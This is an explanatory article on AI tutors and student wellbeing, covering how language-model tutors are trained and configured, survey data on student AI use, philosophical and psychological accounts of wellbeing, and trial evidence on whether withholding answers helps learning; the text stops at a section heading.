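# AI tutors and student wellbeing: the value conflicts, the evidence and the rules in schools

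## What AI tutors are and how they are built

An AI tutor is software that teaches one student at a time, through dialogue or through exercises that adapt to the student's answers. Such programs have existed for several decades, but most new ones run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text and can discuss almost any school subject. The stated purpose of an AI tutor is learning, meaning a lasting gain in what a student can do unaided. Students also have a stake in their wellbeing, which includes their feelings, their privacy and a say in how they spend an evening. These sometimes conflict with learning. When they do, the people who design, buy and regulate AI tutors have to choose, and they make many of the choices in technical settings that students never see.

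### Three kinds of software under one name

People use the name "AI tutor" for rule-based tutoring systems, for language-model products made for schools, and for general chatbots that students use for homework.

The first AI tutors were rule-based computer programs called intelligent tutoring systems, which had mechanical predecessors. In *AI Tutors*, a debate published in 2024, Bailey and Warner describe one of these, the "Automatic Teacher", a testing machine that Sidney Pressey worked on in the 1920s and 1930s. It was meant to reward children with candy for correct answers. Salazar-Gómez and Sarma (2025), in *AI in Education*, credit John Anderson's "cognitive tutors" at Carnegie Mellon University with laying the foundation for much of what language models can now do in teaching.

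An intelligent tutoring system combines knowledge of a subject, a model of the learner and a strategy for choosing the next step (*SocraticRepair*, 2026). Suppose a student has to solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 and writes 6x + 4 − 2 = 16, multiplying only the first term in the bracket. A system that uses model tracing compares this line with a stored account of how people solve such equations, recognises the error and shows the matching hint. With knowledge tracing, the system also lowers its estimate of the probability that the student has mastered the rule for brackets, and picks later exercises accordingly. Constraint-based systems instead check the line against rules that any correct solution must obey. These systems all depend on experts writing down a great deal about one subject, so they are hard to adapt to another. The evidence that they improve learning is mixed, according to *Towards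 Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), a report from a team led by Google DeepMind.

Products built on a language model do not need a hand-written map of each subject. The best known in schools is Khanmigo, which the education charity Khan Academy built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and set to break problems into steps instead of giving answers. Khan Academy has since worked with Google as well. *Partnering with Khan Academy on building AI tools for classrooms* (Carter, 2026) announced visual aids and teacher-controlled practice materials built with Google's Gemini. The organisation that supplies a tutor is therefore often not the one that made the model inside it, though Google does both. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Google began adding Guided Learning, which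 prompts students with step-by-step questions, to every Google Classroom worldwide.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT answer homework questions as they would any other request. Some now have a study mode that guides students instead of giving them answers, which makes them harder to distinguish from school products. *Chrysalis* (2025), for example, lists OpenAI's study mode alongside Khanmigo as a commercial tutor.

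The newer tutors are more fluent than the rule-based ones, but they may adapt less to the individual student. *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Borchers and Shou took 75 real scenarios from an intelligent tutoring system, each containing a problem, the student's correct and incorrect steps, the system's hints and the skills involved. They removed parts of this context and tested whether the language models' replies changed. The replies mostly followed the surface text and made little use of the record of what the student knew. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

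### How many students use AI for schoolwork

Students now commonly use AI for schoolwork. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports results from the 2025 round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. On average across OECD countries, only 14% of students said they never or almost never used AI chatbots for any of the schoolwork purposes in the questionnaire, while about one in five used them almost daily. In the United States, 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). Common Sense Media is an advocacy group, but the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago carried out the survey, with 1,017 respondents aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 (Education Week, 2026). In the United Kingdom, *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) found that 51%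 of 13- to 18-year-olds had used generative AI for homework or coursework, up from 29% in 2023.

These numbers do not match exactly because the surveys cover different ages and use different questions. The surveys also count any use of AI (PISA gives ChatGPT as its example), so they do not show how many students use a product designed to teach.

A change in a percentage can be reported in percentage points or in per cent. The share of American middle-school students using AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025, according to the news site K-12 Dive's account of *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. That is a rise of 16 percentage points, the difference between the two figures, or of 53 per cent, because 16 is 53 per cent of 30. The second number is more than three times the first, though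 both describe the same change, so a reader has to check which one a study is using.

### From base model to classroom

A language-model tutor starts as a base model, a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A base model can continue any text but has no settled role, so it might follow a homework question with the answer or with more homework questions. Developers therefore train it further to imitate example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

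Next comes preference training, which moves the model towards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. Raters typically compare two answers to the same request. Developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The formula predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time if the two numbers are equal, and will choose A about 88% of the time if A's number is higher by 2. The language model then produces many answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds that tend to get a high r, which is called the reward. What goes into the reward depends on the developer's priorities.

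Deciding which answers are better involves a large value judgement. Raters judge a general chatbot's answers roughly by how helpful they are. A complete and correct solution to a practice question is helpful in that sense, but it also removes the practice the question was meant to provide. Jurenka and colleagues argue that the usual definition of helpfulness often conflicts with learning for this reason, and that easy access to expert-sounding answers can leave students with an illusion of mastery.

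Some developers give their models extra training in teaching. Jurenka and colleagues did this for a system called LearnLM-Tutor, and struggled mainly to find examples of good tutoring for it to imitate. They paid human tutors and learners to talk through a chat window, but the conversations were uneven and wandered off the subject. They also had language models play both tutor and learner. When the model playing the learner made a deliberate mistake, the software notified the model playing the tutor, to help it find and correct the error. They turned mathematics word problems with worked solutions into dialogues, and worked with teachers to write a small number of "golden conversations" to a rubric of behaviours the model should learn. The more synthetic material mainly helped the system with substance, such as finding and correcting errors, while the more human material mainly helped with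 manner, including when to encourage and when to pause. Much of how the system responds to a struggling student therefore came from a small set of conversations and the company's rubric for them.

Later in 2024, the same Google effort changed its approach. *LearnLM* (2024) concluded from talks with schools and education companies that ideal tutoring is prohibitively hard to define across ages, subjects and cultures, and that developers or teachers should specify it. Each training conversation therefore now opened with an instruction describing the teaching behaviour in it, and raters judged how well the replies followed that instruction. Specialists in teaching preferred the resulting model to the Gemini version it was built on, with an average preference strength of 13%. Other specialists had played the learner in the conversations they judged, so the figure describes the quality of the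 tutoring as experts see it and does not show what real students would have learned.

This approach leaves much of the value judgement to the next step, the hidden instructions. The vendor (the company or charity that supplies the tutor) writes these instructions, and the model receives them before the student's first message. They may contain strict rules ("do not reveal the answer") and looser guidance ("use a motivating tone"). Gemini's developers give such instructions precedence over anything the student types later, which is a decision to put the vendor's wishes before the student's when the two conflict. Teachers and developers told the *LearnLM* team that they wanted this, so that a rule against giving answers would hold when a student tried to get round it.

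Written instructions cost little, and a vendor can change them without retraining the model. Jurenka and colleagues counted 25 papers that relied on them among the 33 at a 2023 research workshop on generative AI for education. They found the results unreliable. Much of good teaching is hard to put into words, and instructions can only partly override habits the model learned in earlier training. For example, a vendor's instruction "do not reveal the answer" conflicts with a preference for answering that the model learned from ratings someone else collected.

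Ordinary software surrounds the model. Filters scan what the student writes and what the model replies, and block or flag messages about, for example, sex or self-harm. Whoever sets their sensitivity has to balance the risk of letting harmful exchanges through against the risk of blocking innocent questions about biology or war. Account controls determine who gets access. Rojas reported that Google tightened the default AI access for school pupils' accounts in the same package of changes that made Guided Learning more widely available. Dashboards let teachers set work, follow progress and, in some products, read the conversations. Showing teachers more lets them help sooner but reduces students' privacy.

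### Whose aims the tutor serves

An AI tutor might serve the aims of at least five parties. The student may want to understand fractions, or to finish the homework by nine o'clock. Parents tend to care about grades and safety, while the teacher tends to care whether the homework gave real practice. The school is responsible for exam results and for meeting its legal duties. The vendor needs schools to renew their contracts, which usually means students must keep using the product.

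Schools and students can be at odds over blocking software. Common Sense Media found that 44% of American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into a school block on an AI tool. Of these, 59% switched to their own device, or about a quarter of all those who use AI for schoolwork. The schools wanted to reduce AI use or make it safer, but they could no longer see how these students were using it.

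A single student can also want conflicting things from AI. In the same survey, 63% of the teenagers who use AI said they get answers to their schoolwork from it, and 39% said they feel they are missing out on learning when they use it to complete assignments. Jurenka and colleagues interviewed only three adult learners about a programming course. These learners did not want a tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in working things out. They were all studying by choice, and pupils with compulsory homework may feel differently.

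In AI research, alignment means making a system act on the aims that people intend for it. A tutor is aligned with a particular person, such as the teacher, to the extent that its behaviour serves that person's aims. The same behaviour may serve the student's aims badly. Alignment also requires more than following instructions. A tutor that never reveals an answer, as the vendor specified, is poorly aligned with a student who has been stuck for half an hour and needs to see one worked example.

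### Terms for reading the evidence

It is hard to tell from surveys whether a tutor helps or harms students. In the PISA data, students who use AI weekly to help them learn score about as well in science as non-users of similar social background, and those who use it almost daily score lower. Heavy use may have lowered the scores of the daily users, or students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often. The OECD warns against reading such patterns as effects of AI.

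A randomised trial removes this ambiguity by assigning students to the tutor at random. With enough participants, the groups should be similar on average in ability, motivation and home life, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the tutor. A cluster randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as classes or schools. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, set to coach rather than give answers, during their daily remedial mathematics sessions.

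The measured effect of an AI tutor depends on what the comparison group does. Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, reported on a large study in which access to Khanmigo brought no improvement in mathematics beyond that from Khan Academy practice alone. If the comparison group had used no practice software, any benefit of the exercises would have been counted as an effect of the AI.

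Studies that can show cause and effect are recent. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 such studies on generative AI in education in November 2026, up from 20 in March. The count includes quasi-experiments, in which researchers compare groups that were not randomly assigned. Only five of the newly added studies of tools for students took place in American schools, and the March review included no such studies.

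Because tests differ in length and difficulty, researchers often state an effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the average score with the tutor minus the average without it, divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 marks and the tutored group scores 2 marks higher on average, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it.

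Test scores do not show how a tutor behaved while teaching, so researchers also grade its conversations. For *LearnLM*, specialists made 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations. Such work is slow and expensive, so researchers can instead use a second language model as a judge, giving it the conversation and a list of criteria to score it against. A model can grade thousands of conversations in the time a person needs for a few, which lets developers test every small change to a tutor. But the judge has usually had the same kind of preference training as the tutor, so it may share the tutor's bias towards complete and agreeable answers. Its scores are more trustworthy when researchers have compared a sample of them with the verdicts of experienced teachers.

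## What learning and wellbeing mean, and how they can conflict

### Learning, performance and the feeling of having learned

A student who solves ten equations with an AI tutor's hints has performed well, but she has learned from them only if she can do more next week without the hints. Learning can improve even while performance gets worse. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) explains that spreading practice over several days, or making students recall a method from memory, slows them down at the time but helps them remember what they practised. The paper also reports that students' performance tends to decline when they lose AI help they have come to rely on.

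Students also form their own impression of how much they have learned. A tutor can easily collect this impression by asking for a rating at the end of every session, but it can be badly wrong. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested its accuracy in an introductory physics course at Harvard. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly divided the students into two groups for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group heard a fluent lecture, while the other tried the same problems in small teams before the instructor gave the solution. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. Both groups had the same slides, handouts and solutions. The instructors did not see the tests, and the researcher who wrote the tests did not see the teaching materials.

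After each class the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran the experiment in two semesters, and 149 students completed it. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, enough to move a student from the middle of the lecture group to above about 68% of it. But they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class.

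Deslauriers and colleagues suggest several causes. Students seem to have taken the smoothness of a lecture as a sign that they understood it. Those who rated the instructor as effective felt they had learned more, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. Students who knew less physics beforehand were also worse judges of their own learning. Some may have taken the effort they made in active classes as a sign of failure. In interviews with 17 of the students, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion in those classes, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

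Students took the test straight after each class, so it measured what they could do unaided that day, not whether the gain lasted. Active teaching also does not always feel worse to students. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar trial with 146 medical students, who scored 0.27 standard deviations higher after active sessions and rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations higher. These students had already worked in teams during their first year. They also discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, so they probably struggled less than the physics students. In ordinary courses, students seem more likely to feel they have learned a lot from lectures. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*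 found that 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 67.5% in classes with a lot of it.

The feeling of learning is therefore an unreliable and sometimes misleading guide to how much students have learned. This matters for AI tutors because a language model can explain almost anything in the clear, fluent way that misled the physics students.

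Students can learn to discount the feeling. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining these results, and 75% of the students said the talk made them more favourable towards active learning. A tutor could give a similar explanation before its first difficult exercise.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of wellbeing into three families, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises this division and offers a more expansive one. The three families differ on how an unpleasant lesson affects a student's wellbeing.

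Suppose Ruth, who is 13, is stuck on an algebra problem at eight in the evening. Her AI tutor offers hints but will not show her the solution, and she cries. Eventually she solves it, and at 25 she is glad she learned algebra.

According to hedonists, wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration. On this account the evening was bad for Ruth, and only later pleasure (or relief from later pain) can make up for it. Algebra might lead her to a job she enjoys, but if she would have been just as happy in a job without algebra, nothing makes up for the tears except whatever pleasure she gets from being glad about it at 25.

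The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experience they valued, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. A tutor that gave Ruth a permanent and convincing illusion of understanding algebra would be a small version of this machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the hedonist reply that people get more pleasure from immersing themselves in an activity than from aiming at pleasure directly. Hedonism can therefore explain why people care about really understanding things.

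Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. If only present desires count, the tutor should have shown Ruth the solution, because she wanted it at eight o'clock. More developed versions of the theory count desires over a whole life, and some give priority to desires about what kind of life to have. In these versions, satisfying Ruth's later wish to know algebra counts in favour of withholding the solution.

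Ruth's later approval may be weak evidence, though, because she has never lived the life in which she closed the laptop and took up the trumpet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood chooses to remain one without knowing what the alternatives are like. Some desire theorists therefore ask what a person would want if fully informed, but a tutor cannot find this out.

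On objective list theories, some things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If algebra is the right kind of knowledge, Ruth was better off in one respect as soon as she understood it, even if she never came to value it. Critics call such theories elitist because they count things as good for people who don't value them. On a hybrid theory, knowledge benefits a person only if they also enjoy it or want it, which avoids the objection. If the list also includes autonomy, Ruth may have lost something when the tutor overrode her request.

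Under all three accounts, Ruth's tears can be worthwhile over her whole life, but the conditions differ. Under hedonism, she must enjoy life more as a result. Under desire theory, she must want what she gained. Under an objective list theory, gaining the knowledge may be enough. A vendor that measures wellbeing by asking students to choose a smiling or frowning face after each session has in effect adopted a form of hedonism that ignores everything after the session.

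None of these theories settles whether a tutor may make Ruth carry on. A person can believe algebra is good for her and still think it wrong to impose it on her, because that would be paternalism (overriding someone's choice for their own good).

### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Psychologists take a more practical approach and ask what people need to do well. Self-determination theory, as set out in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000), holds that people have three innate needs that must be met for psychological growth and wellbeing. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly, competence is the experience of being able to do things, and relatedness is the experience of belonging. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) applies the theory to education and argues that supporting these needs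 strengthens students' motivation.

In the theory's terms, Ruth feels incompetent while she is stuck. When she solves the problem herself, she has more reason to feel competent than if the tutor had solved it for her. Her autonomy depends more on whether she endorses what she is doing than on whether she works alone. If she accepts the tutor's reason for holding back the solution, she can act autonomously even though the exercise is unpleasant, but a refusal that seems arbitrary to her frustrates her autonomy. The tutor's effect on relatedness may depend on who else is in the house and whether she would otherwise have asked her father for help.

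*Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) combined the results of 90 reports on schoolchildren. Children whose need for autonomy was better satisfied tended to have higher wellbeing, with a correlation (r) of 0.37. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. Children whose need for autonomy was more frustrated tended to have more ill-being, which includes depression, anxiety and burnout (r = 0.34).

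Vite and colleagues found that the link between autonomy and wellbeing was stronger in East Asian studies (0.45) than in those from the United States and Canada (0.27), which is evidence against some critics' view that autonomy is a Western preoccupation. The link between autonomy and lower ill-being, however, was stronger in North America. They also found signs of publication bias, so the true correlations may be smaller. Correlations also don't show how much happier a student would become if a tutor gave her more say.

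### Preparing for adulthood and having a childhood

Ruth's age makes it harder to compare her evening with her later life. One view is that education exists mainly to help children flourish as adults. In *Educational Goods* (2018), Harry Brighouse, Helen Ladd, Susanna Loeb and Adam Swift define educational goods as the knowledge, skills, attitudes and dispositions that help people flourish and contribute to others' flourishing. Most of the benefit comes later, and adulthood lasts much longer than childhood. A child who misses the basics of algebra may also be unable to take later subjects, which gives adults a reason to insist on some lessons she would not choose.

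But a child is already living a life that can go well or badly. A girl with a fatal illness would gain little from preparing for a career, but she could still gain a great deal from an afternoon of play. Brighouse and colleagues accept part of this point, since they treat the goods of childhood, such as play and freedom from worry, as a separate value to weigh against educational goods. The philosopher Nel Noddings goes further, writing in 2003 that "Happiness should be an aim of education" (quoted in Bücker, Nuraydin and colleagues, 2018, *Subjective well-being and academic achievement*).

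Philosophers also disagree about whether these goods matter only for children. Anca Gheaus argues that childhood is valuable in itself, but denies that any goods are valuable only for children. If carefree play is good for adults too, Ruth could in principle make up for a lost evening as an adult, though she may have fewer free evenings by then. Anthony Skelton explores whether children need a different theory of wellbeing from adults. If they do, Ruth's judgement at 25 would not settle what was good for her at 13.

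A designer's view affects ordinary settings, such as when a session ends. If only the adult Ruth will become matters, a tutor should keep her working for as long as she is learning something useful. If her evening also matters in its own right, the tutor needs a stopping point, even when another exercise would help.

### Conflicts over time, of measures and of values

Learning and wellbeing can seem to conflict for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

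In a conflict over time, something unpleasant now makes the same student better off later. Ruth's evening is an example if she learned more by finding the solution herself and the benefit outweighed the distress. How often that happens is largely an empirical question, which research on productive struggle (effort on a hard problem that improves later unaided performance) tries to answer. The right response is to keep the unpleasant part as short as possible without losing the later benefit.

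In a conflict of measures, learning and wellbeing only appear to conflict, because a score for one of them is inaccurate. Suppose a school changes its AI tutor from explaining solutions to asking questions, and students' ratings of how much they learn go down. If they do better on an unaided test a month later and are no less happy, the ratings were wrong and the school should stop relying on them. Practice scores can also mislead, since students who get every question right with hints may be unable to answer any of them alone.

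A learning score can also be accurate but narrow. Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London, argues in Social Science Space's *AI Tutors Support 16 Percent of Learning* (2026) that knowledge of academic subjects is one of seven elements of human intelligence, alongside abilities such as working with others and regulating one's emotions. The 16% in the title is her own estimate, but if she is right that these abilities are part of learning, a tutor that raises algebra scores while reducing time with classmates may improve one kind of learning and weaken another.

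The Harvard experiment involved more than one of these conflicts. The students were wrong to think they had learned less, which was a measurement error. Their frustration was real, and it was worthwhile only if the extra learning was valuable enough to them later.

Learning and wellbeing conflict as values when more learning reduces wellbeing, however both are measured and over whatever period. Suppose a tutor recommends an extra hour of practice every evening for a year, and a boy leaves the orchestra where most of his friends are to make time for it. He learns more mathematics but loses the friendships, and he may never enjoy or use the mathematics enough to make up for them. Someone has to decide how to weigh the mathematics against the friendships.

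How we classify a case depends partly on our theory of wellbeing. If Ruth never enjoys or uses her algebra, a hedonist will count her evening as simply a loss of wellbeing. An objective list theorist may reply that the knowledge was part of her wellbeing, so the choice was between two things that were good for her.

Misclassifying a conflict can do harm. A company that profits from longer sessions has a reason to describe every complaint as a conflict over time and to assume that students will be grateful later. To justify this, it would have to follow students long enough to see whether they benefit. A critic can make the opposite mistake by taking a few tears as proof that a tutor is harmful.

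### Do learning and wellbeing usually go together?

There is a good argument that real conflicts are rare. Competence is one of the three needs, so a student who gets better at algebra should tend to feel better. Wellbeing may also help learning. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between Subjective Well-Being and Academic Achievement in Adolescence* describes the theory that positive emotions widen students' attention and help them build skills, while sadness and anxiety narrow their thinking. If both effects are strong, a designer who supports either learning or wellbeing will usually support both.

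Studies find small positive correlations between academic achievement and wellbeing. Bücker and colleagues combined 47 studies with 38,946 participants and found a correlation of 0.164 (95% confidence interval 0.113 to 0.216) between achievement and subjective wellbeing, which covers people's feelings and their satisfaction with life. If both measures follow bell curves, about 55 of every 100 students in the top half for achievement would also be in the top half for wellbeing, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. *Students' Well-Being and Academic Achievement*, which covers 54,426 people in 81 samples, also reports a small positive relationship. Some individual studies find stronger correlations, such as about 0.35 among secondary pupils in *The mediating role of learning self-efficacy*.

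These figures are evidence against the idea that students generally have to be miserable to do well. They are much less useful for deciding what a tutor should do because, like the PISA figures on AI use, they do not establish cause and effect. A prosperous home, for example, might improve both achievement and wellbeing. Bücker and colleagues note that some studies still find a link after allowing for family background, but only about a quarter of the results they combined came from studies that followed students over time. They call for experiments to determine the direction of causation.

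The correlations also compare different students, whereas a tutor has to choose what to do for one student. Students who sleep well and have quiet homes may be both happier and more successful, but an extra hour of homework might still make each of them less happy. So achievement and wellbeing can be positively correlated across a school even if they conflict for each student every evening. Most of the studies also measured achievement by grades, which are an imperfect measure of learning.

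The argument from competence also has a weakness. Self-determination theory describes the experience of competence, and the physics students felt less competent when they were learning more. A tutor that praised wrong answers might for a while satisfy students' need to feel competent without teaching them anything. The argument works best when students have accurate evidence of their progress, such as a short unaided test that they can compare with last month's.

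Learning and wellbeing probably support each other over the long run for many students, but they may still conflict in a particular lesson.

### Judging educational AI on four dimensions

*AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging educational AI by more than test scores. It uses four dimensions: cognition, agency, emotion and ethics. Cognition covers whether students still do the thinking, and agency covers whether they make informed choices of their own. Emotion includes stress, isolation, confidence and guilt about using AI, while ethics includes privacy, surveillance and academic honesty.

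They argue that harms on these dimensions reinforce one another. A student who lets a chatbot do her thinking may overestimate what she knows and trust the chatbot too much. She then makes fewer decisions herself, loses confidence and relies on it even more. This account is plausible, but it combines findings from separate studies, some of them correlational, and the authors did not test the whole cycle on a group of students.

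The paper ends with a checklist for designers, students and institutions. Its items for designers include preserving mental effort, guarding against overuse and fatigue, and limiting monitoring. The checklist is useful for noticing what a test score leaves out. For example, a company that has measured only grades would have to consider whether students feel watched.

The checklist does not tell a designer what to do when its dimensions conflict. In Ruth's case, concern for her cognition is a reason to hold back the solution, concern for her emotions may be a reason to give it to her, and respect for her agency is a reason to let her choose. The tutor may also have to analyse her messages for signs of distress to notice that she is upset, which intrudes on her privacy. Favero and colleagues do not rank or weight the dimensions or set a minimum standard for any of them, so two designers could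 both follow the checklist and build tutors that treat Ruth in opposite ways.

A designer could fill the gap with a rule, such as holding back the solution for ten minutes and then offering Ruth a choice between a worked example and a break. This would put her effort first, then her own choice. To set the limit at ten minutes, the designer would need evidence about how long struggling remains useful, and would have to judge how much distress is acceptable for the sake of learning algebra.

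## How much a tutor should let a student struggle

Many AI tutors ask questions and withhold answers. The argument for withholding them is that effort builds lasting skill and answers remove the effort. Each of these claims is true for some students and tasks and false for others. Even where both are true, the argument also depends on the student continuing to try without the answer.

### Does effort build lasting skill?

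Spaced practice and recall from memory slow students down but help them remember. The psychologist Robert Bjork calls such methods "desirable difficulties". They help only if the student can overcome them. Recalling how to multiply out a bracket is hard but useful for a student who learned the rule last week, but a student who never learned it has nothing to recall.

In research on productive failure, which Manu Kapur pioneered, students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, and they usually fail. A teacher then explains the standard method, and the students often understand it better than if the explanation had come first. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that the early attempt helps only when a consolidation phase follows, in which the lesson contrasts different cases or builds on what the students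 tried. Productive failure is therefore a reason to delay an explanation, but not to withhold it altogether.

The main evidence against the first premise is the worked-example effect, which John Sweller and others have studied since the 1980s. Beginners often learn more from studying a complete solution than from trying to solve the same problem themselves. The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner facing 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 has to search for any step that might bring her closer to the answer, and the search takes up attention she needs to notice the general method. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* notes that many studies have found benefits from worked examples, particularly for students who know little about the subject. Students need less guidance as they learn more, so examples that help a student at first may waste her time later.

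Language models can write this kind of help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) tested ChatGPT's help with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who received it improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who practised without help.

Kapur's and Sweller's findings conflict less than they first appear to. In both cases the student eventually sees a full solution, and Kapur and Sweller disagree only about whether she should try the problem first. The answer probably depends on whether she knows enough to make a sensible attempt. Nobody can observe at the time whether a struggle is productive, so a tutor has to guess from signs such as whether the student's attempts are changing.

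### Do answers remove the effort?

The best-known test of the second premise took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues first reported it in 2024 in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

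The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. The control classes had their textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and behaved much like ChatGPT. The third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. The instructions told it to ask for the student's work before helping, start with as little information as possible and never give the full solution. They also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

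The results below are scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Condition | Practice score | Unaided exam score | What students believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | (comparison group) |
| GPT Base | 13.7 points higher | 5.4 points lower | That they had learned and performed about as well as the comparison group |
| GPT Tutor | 36.1 points higher | 0.4 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no difference | That they had done better in the exam than the comparison group |

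Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the control classes, but exam scores were 17% lower with GPT Base, a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations. Like the Harvard physics students, these students misjudged their own learning, but they overestimated how much the AI helped. They were willing to give up about two minutes of exam time to have GPT Base and nearly four to have GPT Tutor.

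The harm most likely arose because students copied GPT Base's answers without reading them closely. When Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Its mistakes don't seem to have taught students wrong methods, because when it tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, its users did no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. Its arithmetic errors also lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors, although students should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages, and by the fourth session they most often began by proposing their own answer.

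The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can harm learning when students are free to copy from it, but weaker evidence for withholding answers. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld solutions and had the teachers' notes, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. GPT Tutor's users did far better in practice than the control classes, but no better in the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so it did not test whether any effects lasted.

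*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among American adults recruited online. In the second experiment, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of these, and the control group 77%.

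The loss was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them, though the groups had similar scores on a short pretest.

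Liu and colleagues also argue that AI help makes people give up sooner, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group 11%. However, the experiment was meant to exclude people who could not do basic fractions, and some of them probably stayed in the AI group by using the AI's answers. The second experiment fixed this, and the AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

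Two other trials found that students learned more with unrestricted access to AI. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some had to read alone for the first ten minutes, and some had only the textbook. Students with continuous access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time), although the researchers had predicted the opposite. They also scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students who had only the textbook. Those who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as they could use the tutor, which may have interrupted their reading.

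In the other trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*) asked 211 undergraduates to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and were still ahead a week later. They also enjoyed the work more, by 0.66 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But they were also more likely to break the rules during the first test, which could account for up to a third of the initial gain.

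The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The Turkish students could have the tutor solve the problems they were supposed to practise solving. The economics students had to understand a text and did not see the test questions until later, so the tutor could explain the text but could not do their exercises for them. Contractor and Reyes see the same pattern across 13 randomised experiments. The average effect was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and the losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice in the learner's place. The second premise is therefore about right for practice problems, but it does not cover questions a student asks to understand something.

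### The assistance dilemma

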